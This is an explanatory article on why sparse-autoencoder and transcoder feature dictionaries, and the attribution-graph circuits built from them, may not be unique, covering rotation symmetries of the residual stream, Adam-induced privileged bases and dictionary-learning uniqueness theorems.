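# How non-unique feature bases make neural circuits non-identifiable

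## Features, dictionaries and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside trained neural networks. Researchers in this field often explain a network's behaviour with a circuit, which is a graph whose nodes are internal units of the network and whose edges are the influences between them. They must choose the units before they can draw the graph. In much recent work on language models, the units come from a second network trained on the language model's activations, and repeating that training can produce different units.

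### Activations, neurons and features

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer computes a list of numbers called an activation vector. If the vector has $N$ entries, it is a point in the layer's $N$-dimensional activation space. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, the layers share one running vector per token, called the residual stream. Attention heads add information from other tokens to it. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), small networks that work on one token at a time, add the result of a nonlinear step. At any depth, the residual stream is therefore the sum of the token's initial vector and everything earlier components have added. Circuit analysis relies on this because the sum can be separated into each component's contribution.

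A neuron is a single coordinate of an activation vector. A neuron that is high on the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere is easy to name. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated things, so a neuron is not always the natural unit it appears to be. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), the leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than the activation space has dimensions, so features have to share neurons.

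A neuron can respond to several features even without crowding, when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) gives an example with two features and two neurons. Each neuron initially carries one feature value, $f_1$ or $f_2$. After a 45-degree rotation, the neurons carry $(f_1 - f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$. Both neurons now respond to both features, but the feature directions are still at right angles, and rotating back restores the original values exactly. Random starting weights also sometimes place several features on one neuron without crowding.

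For this reason researchers moved from neurons to directions. A feature here is a direction in activation space taken to stand for one property of the input, such as "the text is in French". The working assumption is that an activation vector is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation with known counterexamples. They also caution that, although researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, this direction may not be the only internal representation of refusal, or all of it.

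### How a sparse autoencoder works

Nobody hands the researcher a list of feature directions, so the list has to come from the activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rebuild activation vectors from a few active units. For an activation vector $x$ it computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = D z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ multiplies the activation and produces one number for each of $K$ latents. $K$ is larger than $N$, and Barez and colleagues give four to eight times $N$ as standard for the middle layers of the residual stream. The sparsifying step $\sigma$ then sets most of these numbers to zero, which leaves the code $z$. The decoder $D$ has one column per latent, and these columns are the dictionary. The output $\hat{x}$ is the sum of the active latents' columns, each multiplied by its latent's value, plus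 a constant. Each latent thus has a direction it reads (its encoder row) and a direction it writes (its decoder column).

The classic version uses a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and trains on the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

averaged over a large sample of activations. The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latent values, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. A direct count of active latents would express the aim better, but its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent could learn nothing from it. The L1 penalty has a side effect: it pushes down the values of latents that ought to be active. It also invites a cheat, in which the SAE shrinks every latent value and lengthens the decoder columns to compensate. The usual remedy is to hold each column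 at length one.

A TopK SAE needs only the reconstruction term in its loss, without the penalty, because its $\sigma$ keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Reported values of $k$ are commonly between 32 and 150.

Both losses reward accurate reconstruction with few active latents, and neither includes a term for what the latents mean. People or automated pipelines label each latent after training by looking at the inputs that activate it. If two dictionaries reconstruct equally well and equally sparsely, the loss does not favor either one.

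### Transcoders

An SAE describes the state of a layer at one point. It leaves open how the network got from one state to the next, and in an MLP that step is nonlinear. A transcoder is a sparse network trained to predict a layer's output from its input:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x^{\text{in}} + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat{x}^{\text{out}} = W_{\text{out}}\,z + b_{\text{out}},$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{transcoder}} = \lVert x^{\text{out}} - \hat{x}^{\text{out}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

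A transcoder uses nearly the same formulas as an SAE, but it is trained to predict the MLP's output instead of reconstructing its input. Each latent reads a direction before the MLP and writes a direction after it, so it replaces part of the MLP's computation.

The best-documented use of transcoders for circuits is *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025). The team trained cross-layer transcoders, with 300,000 to 10 million latents on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. When the team replaced the 18-layer model's MLPs with the 10-million-latent transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on about half of their test prompts.

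### From latents to a circuit

Ameisen and colleagues build attribution graphs, each of which describes a single prompt. They first run the model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and normalisation factors, which they then hold fixed. Next, they replace the MLPs with the transcoder and add back any difference between its output and the real MLP output as a constant. The resulting "local replacement model" matches the original's activations and outputs exactly on that prompt, and its only remaining nonlinearity is the threshold inside each latent.

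The nodes are the latents active on the prompt (separately for each token position), the token embeddings, the added-back differences, and the candidate output tokens. The edge from a source latent $s$ to a target latent $t$ carries the attribution

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the value of the source latent and $w_{s \to t}$ measures how strongly its written directions reach the direction that the target reads, summed over all linear paths between them. In the simplest case, with one direct path and no normalisation, $w_{s \to t}$ is just the dot product of the source's decoder column and the target's encoder row. If the source has value 3 and the dot product is 0.5, the edge is worth 1.5. The incoming edges of a latent add up to its value before the threshold. If that total is 2, the source accounts for three quarters of it.

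One of their cases is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". In the simplified graph, paths run from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to latents that promote the matching initial, then to latents for "say DAG", and then to the output.

An unpruned graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. The pruning algorithm takes the absolute value of every edge and divides each node's incoming edges by their sum. It then adds up each node's influence on the output over all direct and indirect paths. By default it keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of that influence, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. Ameisen and colleagues chose these thresholds by hand and call the choice arbitrary. For another acronym prompt, lowering the node threshold from 0.95 to 0.7 reduces the graph from 236 nodes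 to 27. After pruning, a researcher usually merges latents with similar roles into "supernodes", a step that Ameisen and colleagues call somewhat subjective.

The added-back differences between the real output and the rebuilt one appear in the graph as error nodes. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced backward stops there, and the node cannot be labeled. Sometimes little is lost, but when Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. Because error nodes hold whatever the dictionary failed to rebuild, a different dictionary also produces different error nodes.

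### The hope of one complete list

Much of this work is motivated by the hope of a method that could "identify and enumerate over all features in a model", as Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022. In 2023 Chris Olah, who later co-wrote *Circuit Tracing*, discussed what such a method might allow, such as checking that a model will never lie. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) traces the ambition to these two texts.

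Such a check needs a complete list of features, since a missing feature could be the one that matters. It also seems to need a unique list, as Paulo and Belrose point out. If two equally good lists disagree about which features exist, a feature's absence from one of them is weak evidence that the model lacks it. No general result guarantees uniqueness. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, lists as an open question which assumptions make an SAE's dictionary unique apart from order and scale.

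### What "identifiable" means

A quantity is identifiable if the data and the stated criteria determine it, except for harmless changes. Suppose activations fill a plane, and the dictionary must contain two directions whose weighted sums reconstruct every point, with weights of either sign. The horizontal and vertical axes work, but so does the same pair rotated by 30 degrees, or any two directions that do not lie on one line, so the dictionary is not identifiable. Now suppose that every activation lies on one axis or the other, and that each code may use only one direction. The rotated pair no longer works and only the axes remain, so the dictionary is identifiable when the data are sparse and the criteria require sparsity.

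Reordering or rescaling the latents of an SAE does not change the meaning of a circuit built from them. If the encoder rows and decoder columns are shuffled together, the SAE still computes the same function. Doubling the encoder weights and bias of a ReLU latent and halving its decoder column leaves its contribution to the reconstruction unchanged. Its outgoing attributions also stay the same, because the activation is twice as large and the decoder column is half as long. Its incoming attributions all double, but each source's share of the total is unchanged, and the pruning algorithm uses these shares.

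Even a stable dictionary can allow several codes for the same activation. Suppose the dictionary contains the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$. The activation $(2,1)$ is twice the first direction plus the second, and it is also the first plus the third. Both codes are exact and use two latents, so counting active latents alone cannot distinguish them.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) defines an SAE as nearly identifiable if, with unlimited data, two independent training runs give approximately the same dictionary and codes, after reordering the latents and, in designs that allow negative latent values, flipping signs where needed. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which the SAE must recover the true features that generated the activations, up to order and scale. Nobody can check this directly for a real language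 model, because its true features are unknown, whereas anyone with enough computing power can train an SAE twice and compare the results. If the runs disagree, at least one has failed to recover the true features, but agreement doesn't show that they succeeded, since both may have made the same mistake.

### Coordinates, dictionary, circuit

Discussions of non-uniqueness often run together three questions that can have different answers.

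The coordinates of activation space are fixed in the hidden layer of an MLP, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. In the residual stream, according to Barez and colleagues, no operation singles out the neuron axes, so one could rotate the space and adjust the surrounding weights to match. But a rotation moves all feature directions together and preserves the angles between them, so a space without preferred axes can still have a unique dictionary.

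Even when the coordinates are fixed, the dictionary may not be unique, because several dictionaries might meet the training objective about equally well. When Paulo and Belrose retrained a large SAE with a different random seed, they found that only 30% of latents had a close match.

Even when researchers agree on a dictionary, it does not determine a unique circuit. The graph also depends on pruning thresholds and on grouping by hand, and redundant pathways in the network can leave more than one candidate circuit for a behaviour.

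The hypothesis is that uncertainty about the dictionary carries over to the circuit. This is somewhat plausible because of how the graph is built. Its nodes are latents, and each attribution is computed from the source's value, the directions the source writes and the direction the target reads, all of which come from the trained dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues switched off latents one by one on 20 prompts and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence in the graph and the measured effect on later latents. This is good evidence that the influences are real for these latents, but it does not settle the question, because a second dictionary with different latents might do as well on the same test.

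The non-uniqueness of features might also carry over to circuits only in part. Two dictionaries may split the word "Digital" and its first letter into different features and still yield graphs in which the word leads to the letter D. Only comparisons between dictionaries can show whether circuits agree at this coarser level when their individual nodes differ.

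## Rotations of activation space and the directions a network fixes

The first source of freedom is the choice of coordinates. Anyone can rotate a transformer's residual stream and adjust the weights so that every output stays exactly the same. A rotation here means multiplication by an orthogonal matrix $R$, a square matrix with $R^\top R = I$. It preserves lengths and angles, and its transpose $R^\top$ undoes it. (Reflections also count.)

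### Why the residual stream can rotate

Before a block of a modern transformer reads the residual stream, a step called RMSNorm brings the vector to a standard length:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert_2 / \sqrt{N}}.$$

The model then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, its gain. Because a matrix $W$ always follows, one can multiply the gains into the columns of $W$ and set them all to one. After this folding, replace every residual vector $x$ with $Rx$ and go through the network:

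1. **Normalising.** $Rx$ is as long as $x$, so $\mathrm{RMSNorm}(Rx) = R\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)$.
2. **Reading.** The query, key and value matrices, the first MLP matrix and the final unembedding all read a normalised vector $u$, which is now $Ru$. Replace each such matrix $W$ with $WR^\top$. The result is $WR^\top R u = Wu$, as before.
3. **Writing.** The embeddings, the attention output matrices and the last MLP matrix write to the stream. Replace each of these with $RW$, and every written vector $y$ becomes $Ry$.
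4. **Adding.** $Rx + Ry = R(x + y)$, so the sum is the old stream, rotated.

For example, a quarter turn takes the vector $(3,4)$ to $(-4,3)$. The same turn takes the matrix row $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$, so the row's dot product with the vector is still 3.

Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026) stress in *ARO*, a paper on training methods, that all layers must share the same $R$, because each layer's output is added to the residual stream and must use the same coordinates. They tested this on a small untrained transformer with about a million parameters. A shared rotation left the predictions essentially unchanged, while separate random rotations for each matrix shifted them noticeably. Older models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates, an operation that does not commute with a rotation. When the same test used LayerNorm, the shared rotation shifted the predictions only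 very slightly.

### Attention heads and neurons

Each attention head has a second, separate freedom. The head turns each token's residual vector into a shorter value vector, averages the value vectors across tokens, and multiplies the average by an output matrix. Rotating the value vectors rotates their average in the same way, so putting the inverse rotation into the output matrix leaves the head's output unchanged. Bento and Seabra (2026), in *Gauge Quant*, note that each head can have its own rotation, except that query heads sharing one set of keys and values must also share a rotation. Any invertible matrix would cancel in the same way, but they use only rotations because these also preserve weight decay, a training penalty on the squared size of the weights.

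Attention depends on the dot products of queries and keys, which stay the same if both rotate together. But many models use rotary position encoding, which turns each pair of coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position. In these models, only rotations that commute with all of these turns preserve the dot products, which leaves one free angle per pair. A head of width 64 therefore has 32 free angles for rotating queries and keys, compared with 2,016 for values and outputs.

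The weights around an MLP's hidden layer cannot absorb a general rotation, because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. For example, rotating $(1,-1)$ by 45 degrees gives $(1.41, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Applying ReLU first gives $(1,0)$, which then rotates to $(0.71, 0.71)$. The weights can still absorb reordering the neurons or rescaling them by positive numbers, as with the ReLU latents of an SAE. Gated MLPs, which multiply two hidden vectors coordinate by coordinate, cannot absorb a general rotation either.

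Bento and Seabra trained rotations for the heads and MLPs of two language models to avoid very large values in any single coordinate. In the MLPs, the rotation had to stay in the model as an extra multiplication. On a short test passage, Qwen-2.5 0.5B had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower is better) of 9.56 both with the rotations and after the same fine-tuning without them. When they rounded the weights to four bits, perplexity was 16.76 with the rotations and 27.69 without them. Rounding treats each coordinate separately, so the choice of coordinates affected the result.

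### What singles out directions in practice

A privileged basis is a set of coordinate axes that the architecture or training singles out, so rotating them would change something. An MLP's architecture gives its hidden layer a privileged basis. Researchers have also found trained transformers in which a few residual stream coordinates regularly take much larger values than the rest, although by the argument above the residual stream should have no privileged basis.

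Per-channel gains are an obvious possible cause. Folding removes them from the finished network, but during training they are parameters tied to particular axes. Models seem to have little need for them, however. In *Privacy from Symmetry*, Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues (2026) replaced the gains with a single number per normalisation step, which makes the symmetry exact without folding, and reported that perplexity rose by only 0.4% after fine-tuning. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated the cause of the effect directly. They confidently ruled out layer normalisation and the limited precision of computer arithmetic, and tentatively attributed the effect to Adam, the standard optimiser for language models.

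An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Plain gradient descent moves the weights against the gradient, so if the coordinates rotate, the step rotates with them. Adam instead divides each entry of the update by a running estimate of that entry's typical size. For a gradient of $(3,4)$, Adam's first step has the same size in both coordinates, so it lies along $(1,1)$. If we rotate the coordinates so that the same gradient becomes $(5,0)$, the step lies along $(1,0)$, which is $(0.6, 0.8)$ in the old coordinates, so changing the axes alone has changed the direction in which Adam moves the weights.

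*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) tests this in a small model that multiplies two matrices. A rotation that mixes all the coordinates changed Adam's fitted matrix by about a third of its size, while reordering coordinates and flipping signs changed it only by rounding error. Neither kind of change affected gradient descent. Per-channel gains behave similarly. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) inserted fixed rotations into a trained 125-million-parameter transformer and measured how well per-channel adjustments could undo them. The relative error left was 0.05 for a reordering with sign flips and 0.34 for a rotation that mixed all coordinates.

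The LessWrong post *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* also gives direct evidence from a language model. It reproduces the large-valued coordinates in a 12-million-parameter model trained on short stories, and the privileged basis did not appear when stochastic gradient descent (SGD) replaced Adam. *S2D* (2026) cites findings that SGD-trained models have far fewer extreme values and that rotating the basis in which Adam trains can remove the outliers without hurting performance. However, *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Zhang, Maes and colleagues, 2025) reports that Adam trains transformers less well when the parameter space is rotated at random. This need not conflict with the rotation result cited in *S2D*, which concerns a rotation chosen to decorrelate the model.

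The evidence that Adam causes the privileged basis is fairly strong, but the mechanism is still unclear. Diego Caples, a co-author of the LessWrong post, says only that Adam's per-coordinate statistics "somehow" cause features to align with the axes. A privileged basis also does not identify the features. A few very large coordinates show that the axes differ from random directions, but not that each axis stands for one property of the input.

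### Whether separate training runs agree

A privileged basis would be more useful for interpretation if it were also convergent, meaning that every training run arrived at the same one. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) tested image networks for both properties.

For the first, they took a convolutional network with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images. They applied a random rotation to the inputs of one layer's nonlinearity, froze that layer, retrained everything after it, and then did the same for the next layer. Even after retraining, the error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had never learned anything, so these networks depend on the axes of their activation space.

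For the second, they trained pairs of networks from different random starting weights and matched their neurons as closely as they could. Making the networks up to 32 times wider barely changed the correlation between paired neurons. At all but the narrowest widths, two untrained networks matched better than two trained ones. Brown and colleagues raised the agreement by giving both networks the same frozen first two blocks, in a convolutional network with residual connections and in a vision transformer. So a network can need a particular kind of basis even though the task doesn't determine which basis of that kind it gets.

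Oskin reports something similar for language models. He trained transformers from different seeds and aligned two of them by their read-outs, the directions that the unembedding uses to score next tokens. After this alignment, the two models' concept directions in their middle layers were 89.7° apart on average, compared with 91.4° for random orientations and about 20° for repeated measurements within one model. Both models were trained with a version of Adam, so whatever bias Adam has toward the axes did not align their concept directions. This is one comparison at one model size in a single-author preprint, but it agrees with the image results.

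### McCann's rotation hypothesis

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) makes the much stronger claim that independently trained transformers compute the same function in residual streams that differ by a uniformly random rotation. This single-author preprint deserves some care because its results are not all consistent with one another.

McCann trained a tiny transformer on a bracket-matching task and also used nine public copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model with a 512-dimensional residual stream, each trained from a different seed. He trained an SAE on one Pythia model and applied it to the activations of another. In most layers it reconstructed them worse than a constant guess would. He then used one batch of text to find the rotation that best aligned the two models' activations. With that rotation applied, the same SAE explained 85–99% of the variance. The rotation looked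 random by every test he tried. For example, its distance from the identity matrix averaged 31.99, compared with about 32.00 for a random rotation in 512 dimensions.

The failure without alignment is believable and is a good reason not to move a dictionary between models without adjusting it. The success with alignment is weaker evidence than it looks. In the tiny model, McCann also fed an SAE random Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, and the SAE explained 94–98% of the variance. Real activations after alignment reached about 98–99%. Most of that score may come from matching the overall spread of the activations, which does not require the two models to share features.

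A more direct check is whether the same latent responds to the same text in both models. The average correlation between a latent's values in the two Pythia models was close to zero before rotation and 0.25–0.44 after it, depending on the layer. Rotation clearly helps, but the individual features are still far from matching.

McCann trained a separate SAE on each model and compared their decoder columns. In the intermediate layers, at least 99% of latents had a partner with cosine similarity above 0.5, and the average best match was 0.91–0.93. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) These similarities are much higher than expected if the two residual streams really differ by a random rotation. In 512 dimensions, the best match for a latent among 4,096 unrelated directions would have a cosine of about 0.16.

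McCann's explanation is that the decoders agree while the encoders read from a rotated frame. This is hard to accept because the decoder has to reconstruct the activations, so if they rotate, its directions should rotate with them. Prior alignment does not explain the match either, because the method described in the paper compares the decoder columns without rotating them first.

The decoders may match because the SAEs started from the same random weights. The paper does not say whether they did. McCann trained the Pythia SAEs on only 256 sequences of 256 tokens. If the starting weights were shared, decoder columns that barely moved during such a short run would still resemble each other at the end. Publishing the starting weights, or repeating the comparison with different ones, would settle this. Until then, the decoder matches are not good evidence that the models share features.

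McCann's hypothesis concerns different networks. Even if it is right, it does not explain why two dictionaries trained on a single network differ, since both learn from the same activations.

### Relabelling coordinates and mixing features

For a single network, rotating the weights merely relabels the coordinates, and a dictionary can rotate along with them. If every activation $x$ becomes $Rx$, replace the decoder $D$ with $RD$, the encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ with $W_{\text{enc}}R^\top$, and the decoder's constant $b_{\text{dec}}$ with $Rb_{\text{dec}}$. Every latent then has the same value as before on every input. The reconstruction error has the same length, and the sparsity penalty is unchanged. A dot product between what one latent writes and what another reads also stays the same. A circuit built from the rotated dictionary therefore has the same nodes and the same attributions. (Training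 a new SAE on the rotated activations is a different matter. If Adam trains it, the result need not be an exact rotated copy.)

Rotational freedom undermines identifiability indirectly. The residual stream has no built-in axes that correspond to features, so researchers must choose feature directions by some added criterion, and several sets of directions may satisfy it equally well.

To see what has to be decided, place $T$ activation vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix $X$. Leaving aside the constant and any reconstruction error, a dictionary explains them as

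$$X = DZ,$$

where the columns of $Z$ are the codes. Now take any invertible matrix $M$ with one row and one column per latent. Then

$$X = DZ = (DM)(M^{-1}Z).$$

The new dictionary $DM$ with codes $M^{-1}Z$ fits every activation exactly as well as the old pair. Unless $M$ only reorders or rescales the latents, the new directions include weighted sums of several old ones.

The two operations are easy to confuse because both can be rotations. Rotating the residual stream turns $X$ into $RX = (RD)Z$, which changes the activations but not the codes. The matrix $M$ instead changes the codes while the activations stay fixed, so a latent that was active on French text may become active on a mixture of French and legal text even though the network is the same. Reconstruction alone cannot rule this out, so the choice between the two sets of codes depends on their sparsity.

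### Two features, two dictionaries

A two-dimensional example shows when sparsity can decide. One dictionary contains the directions

$$f_1 = (1,0), \qquad f_2 = (0,1),$$

and the other contains the same pair rotated by 45 degrees:

$$g_1 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,1), \qquad g_2 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(-1,1).$$

Both reconstruct every point in the plane exactly, so the only loss is the L1 penalty, the sum of the codes' absolute values. For simplicity, the codes here can be negative. A ReLU SAE would need an extra latent for each opposite direction, but the comparison would come out the same.

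Take the activation $(2,0)$, which lies on the $f_1$ axis. The $f$ dictionary codes it as $(2,0)$, with one active latent and a cost of 2. The $g$ dictionary needs $(1.41, -1.41)$, with two active latents and a cost of 2.83. For an activation on the $g_1$ axis the positions are reversed. The average costs for activations of length one are:

| Where the activations lie | Average cost with $f$ | Average cost with $g$ | Cheaper dictionary |
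|---|---|---|---|
| On the $f$ axes | 1.00 | 1.41 | $f$ |
| On the $g$ axes | 1.41 | 1.00 | $g$ |
| Evenly round the circle | 1.27 | 1.27 | Neither |
| Half on the $f$ axes, half on the $g$ axes | 1.21 | 1.21 | Neither |

When activations are spread evenly around the circle, every rotation of the pair has the same average penalty, $4/\pi$. Counting active latents doesn't distinguish the rotations either, since almost every point needs two. The data contain no preferred directions, so if a training run returns $f$ rather than another rotation, that choice is arbitrary.

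The last row shows a different kind of tie. These activations have clear structure, but a dictionary with only two directions cannot capture all of it. Both $f$ and $g$ have an average loss of 1.21, and any rotation between them has a higher loss. Two training runs could therefore settle on different dictionaries, neither of which a small rotation would improve.

The same problem arises in independent component analysis, a method that tries to recover separate sources from recordings of their mixtures. It can separate two voices recorded by two microphones by looking for a pair of signals that are statistically independent. The method can separate all the sources only if at most one is Gaussian. Two independent Gaussian signals with equal variance form a round cloud of points, and they remain independent and Gaussian after any rotation, so the original pair can't be identified from the data.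 Sparse dictionaries likewise need data that are far from a round cloud, and their uniqueness theorems limit how many latents each code may use.

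## Superposition and when a sparse dictionary is unique

Superposition is a second source of non-uniqueness. When a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, the feature directions cannot all be linearly independent, so a single activation vector has many exact codes. Requiring sparsity can sometimes make the code unique, and sometimes even the dictionary. Mathematicians found sufficient conditions for this before anyone trained SAEs on language models, but real SAEs don't meet several of them.

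### More features than dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) demonstrated superposition in very small networks trained to compress a list of feature values into a shorter hidden vector and then reconstruct the list. When features were often active, the networks stored about as many features as they had hidden dimensions and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely active, they stored more features than dimensions by using overlapping directions.

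Overlap causes interference, meaning that a reading along one feature's direction also picks up part of any other active feature that overlaps with it. In the smallest case, two features with non-negative values $f_1$ and $f_2$ share one dimension and point in opposite directions, so the hidden value is $h = f_1 - f_2$. If only the first is active, $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ correctly returns $f_1$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ correctly returns zero. If both are active, they partly cancel. If each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the other, both are active on only about one in 200 of the inputs where either is active. Shi and colleagues explain that the share of variance a ReLU decoder misses shrinks towards zero as the features become sparser, while every linear decoder misses at least half of each feature's variance.

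Collisions matter for identifiability because they hide the true feature values. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three features in two dimensions, along $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. If the true values are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is $(0.5, 0.2)$. An SAE that has learned exactly these directions returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0. This code is wrong, but it reconstructs the activation perfectly and is sparser than the true one. Since an SAE receives only the activation, no criterion that rewards sparsity could recover these true values.

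### Several codes for one activation

The same difficulty arises without opposite directions, as in the earlier example of the activation $(2,1)$. With the third direction scaled to length one, its dictionary is

$$d_1 = (1,0), \qquad d_2 = (0,1), \qquad d_3 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,1).$$

The two exact codes are now

$$(2,1) = 2d_1 + d_2 = d_1 + \sqrt2\, d_3.$$

Both codes still use two latents, but the L1 penalty can distinguish them because it is 3 for the first and $1 + \sqrt2 \approx 2.41$ for the second.

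For any number $t$, the code $(2-t,\ 1-t,\ \sqrt2\,t)$ also gives $(2,1)$. Setting $t=0$ or $t=1$ produces the two codes above, and most other values of $t$ activate all three latents. More generally, if codes may use every latent with either sign, $K$ latents in $N$ dimensions leave at least $K-N$ free numbers for each activation. For an SAE with 4,096 latents on 768-dimensional activations, a size that Nelson and colleagues tested, this bound is 3,328.

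The L1 penalty settles the example without any information about which features the network used. If the network built $(2,1)$ from $d_1$ and $d_2$, the cheaper code is the wrong one. There are also ties that the penalty cannot break. In three dimensions, take the unit vectors

$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,0,1), \qquad \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(-1,0,1), \qquad \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(0,1,1), \qquad \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(0,-1,1).$$

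The first two add up to $(0,0,\sqrt2)$, and so do the last two. Each code has two active latents and an L1 norm of 2.

### When the codes are unique

If every set of $2k$ columns of a fixed dictionary $D$ is linearly independent, such ties cannot occur between exact codes with at most $k$ active latents each. Suppose two such codes, $z$ and $z'$, give the same activation, so $Dz = Dz'$. Then $D(z - z') = 0$, and $z - z'$ has at most $2k$ nonzero entries. A weighted sum of linearly independent columns is zero only if every weight is zero, so $z = z'$. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, call this independence requirement the spark condition.

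In the plane, the condition cannot hold for $k=2$, because it would require four linearly independent columns. It holds for $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ with $k=1$, since no two of them lie on the same line through the origin.

Almost every matrix satisfies the condition once the activation space has at least $2k$ dimensions, according to *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016). But independent columns can still be very close to dependent. Two quite different codes then give nearly the same activation, and a small reconstruction error is enough to make them hard to tell apart. Checking the condition for a given large dictionary is also NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

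### When the dictionary is unique

An SAE has to learn the dictionary as well as the codes, so a different dictionary with the same number of columns might explain the same data equally sparsely. Hillar and Sommer proved that if the original dictionary satisfies the spark condition and there are enough suitable samples, any such alternative is the original with its columns reordered and rescaled. Unlike earlier results, theirs does not assume that the competing dictionary also satisfies the spark condition.

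The argument is easiest when every code uses only one latent, so that each sample lies along a single column of the true dictionary. If the samples cover all $K$ columns, a competing dictionary with $K$ columns must have exactly one along each of these lines.

With $k$ active latents, the samples that share one set of active latents lie in a $k$-dimensional subspace. A competing dictionary could represent these samples using different sets of $k$ latents, but it has only $\binom{K}{k}$ such sets. With more than $(k-1)\binom{K}{k}$ samples, at least $k$ must use the same set. If the samples are in general position, these $k$ span the subspace, so the competing dictionary must contain $k$ columns that span it too. Repeating this for several overlapping sets recovers the individual directions, because two subspaces that share one latent intersect in that latent's line.

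Garfinkle and Hillar showed that $K$ well-chosen sets are enough. (They arrange the latents in a circle and take every run of $k$ neighbours.) The number of samples is then

$$T = K(k-1)\binom{K}{k} + K.$$

For $K=10$ and $k=2$ this gives $10 \times 45 + 10 = 460$. For a dictionary of realistic size, with $K = 16{,}384$ and $k = 64$, it is of order $10^{186}$, far more activations than anyone could collect.

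That number is sufficient, but nobody has shown that it is necessary. It comes from a worst case in which the competing dictionary spreads the samples as thinly as possible. Even for $K=10$ and $k=2$, the proven requirement depends heavily on how we choose the samples. Hillar and Sommer's main theorem uses 4,050 samples, but they also prove that, for a known dictionary that satisfies the spark condition, 135 random samples (three from each possible pair of latents) are enough with probability one. In small simulations by Garfinkle and Hillar, recovery became almost certain at a small fraction of their bound. The enormous value of $T$ therefore means that we can't use this theorem to certify that large dictionaries are unique, but it is no evidence that they are non-unique.

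Garfinkle and Hillar also allow for noise. If a competing dictionary reconstructs every sample to within a small enough error, its columns differ from the true ones by at most a constant times that error. Their theorem also covers a competing dictionary with more columns than the true one, but the guarantee weakens quickly. With the circular arrangement, each surplus column removes up to $k-1$ true columns from the guarantee. For $K = 16{,}384$ and $k = 64$, the guarantee covers only 10,084 true columns when there are a hundred surplus columns. This matters for SAEs because researchers choose the number of latents without knowing how many features there are.

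### Assumptions that real SAEs break

The theorems assume that every activation is a combination of at most $k$ columns of one true dictionary, plus a little noise. A TopK SAE forces its own codes to be sparse, but this does not make the activations themselves sparse combinations of any dictionary's columns. On activations of the small language model Pythia-160M, scaled to length one, a TopK SAE trained by Nelson and colleagues had a mean squared error of 0.166. The reconstruction error was therefore typically about 0.4 times as long as the activation, which seems too large to count as the small noise the theorems assume.

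The uniqueness theorems also apply only to dictionaries that meet the reconstruction and sparsity targets on every sample, and gradient descent is not guaranteed to find one. Two training runs can therefore stop at different dictionaries that miss these targets without contradicting the theorems.

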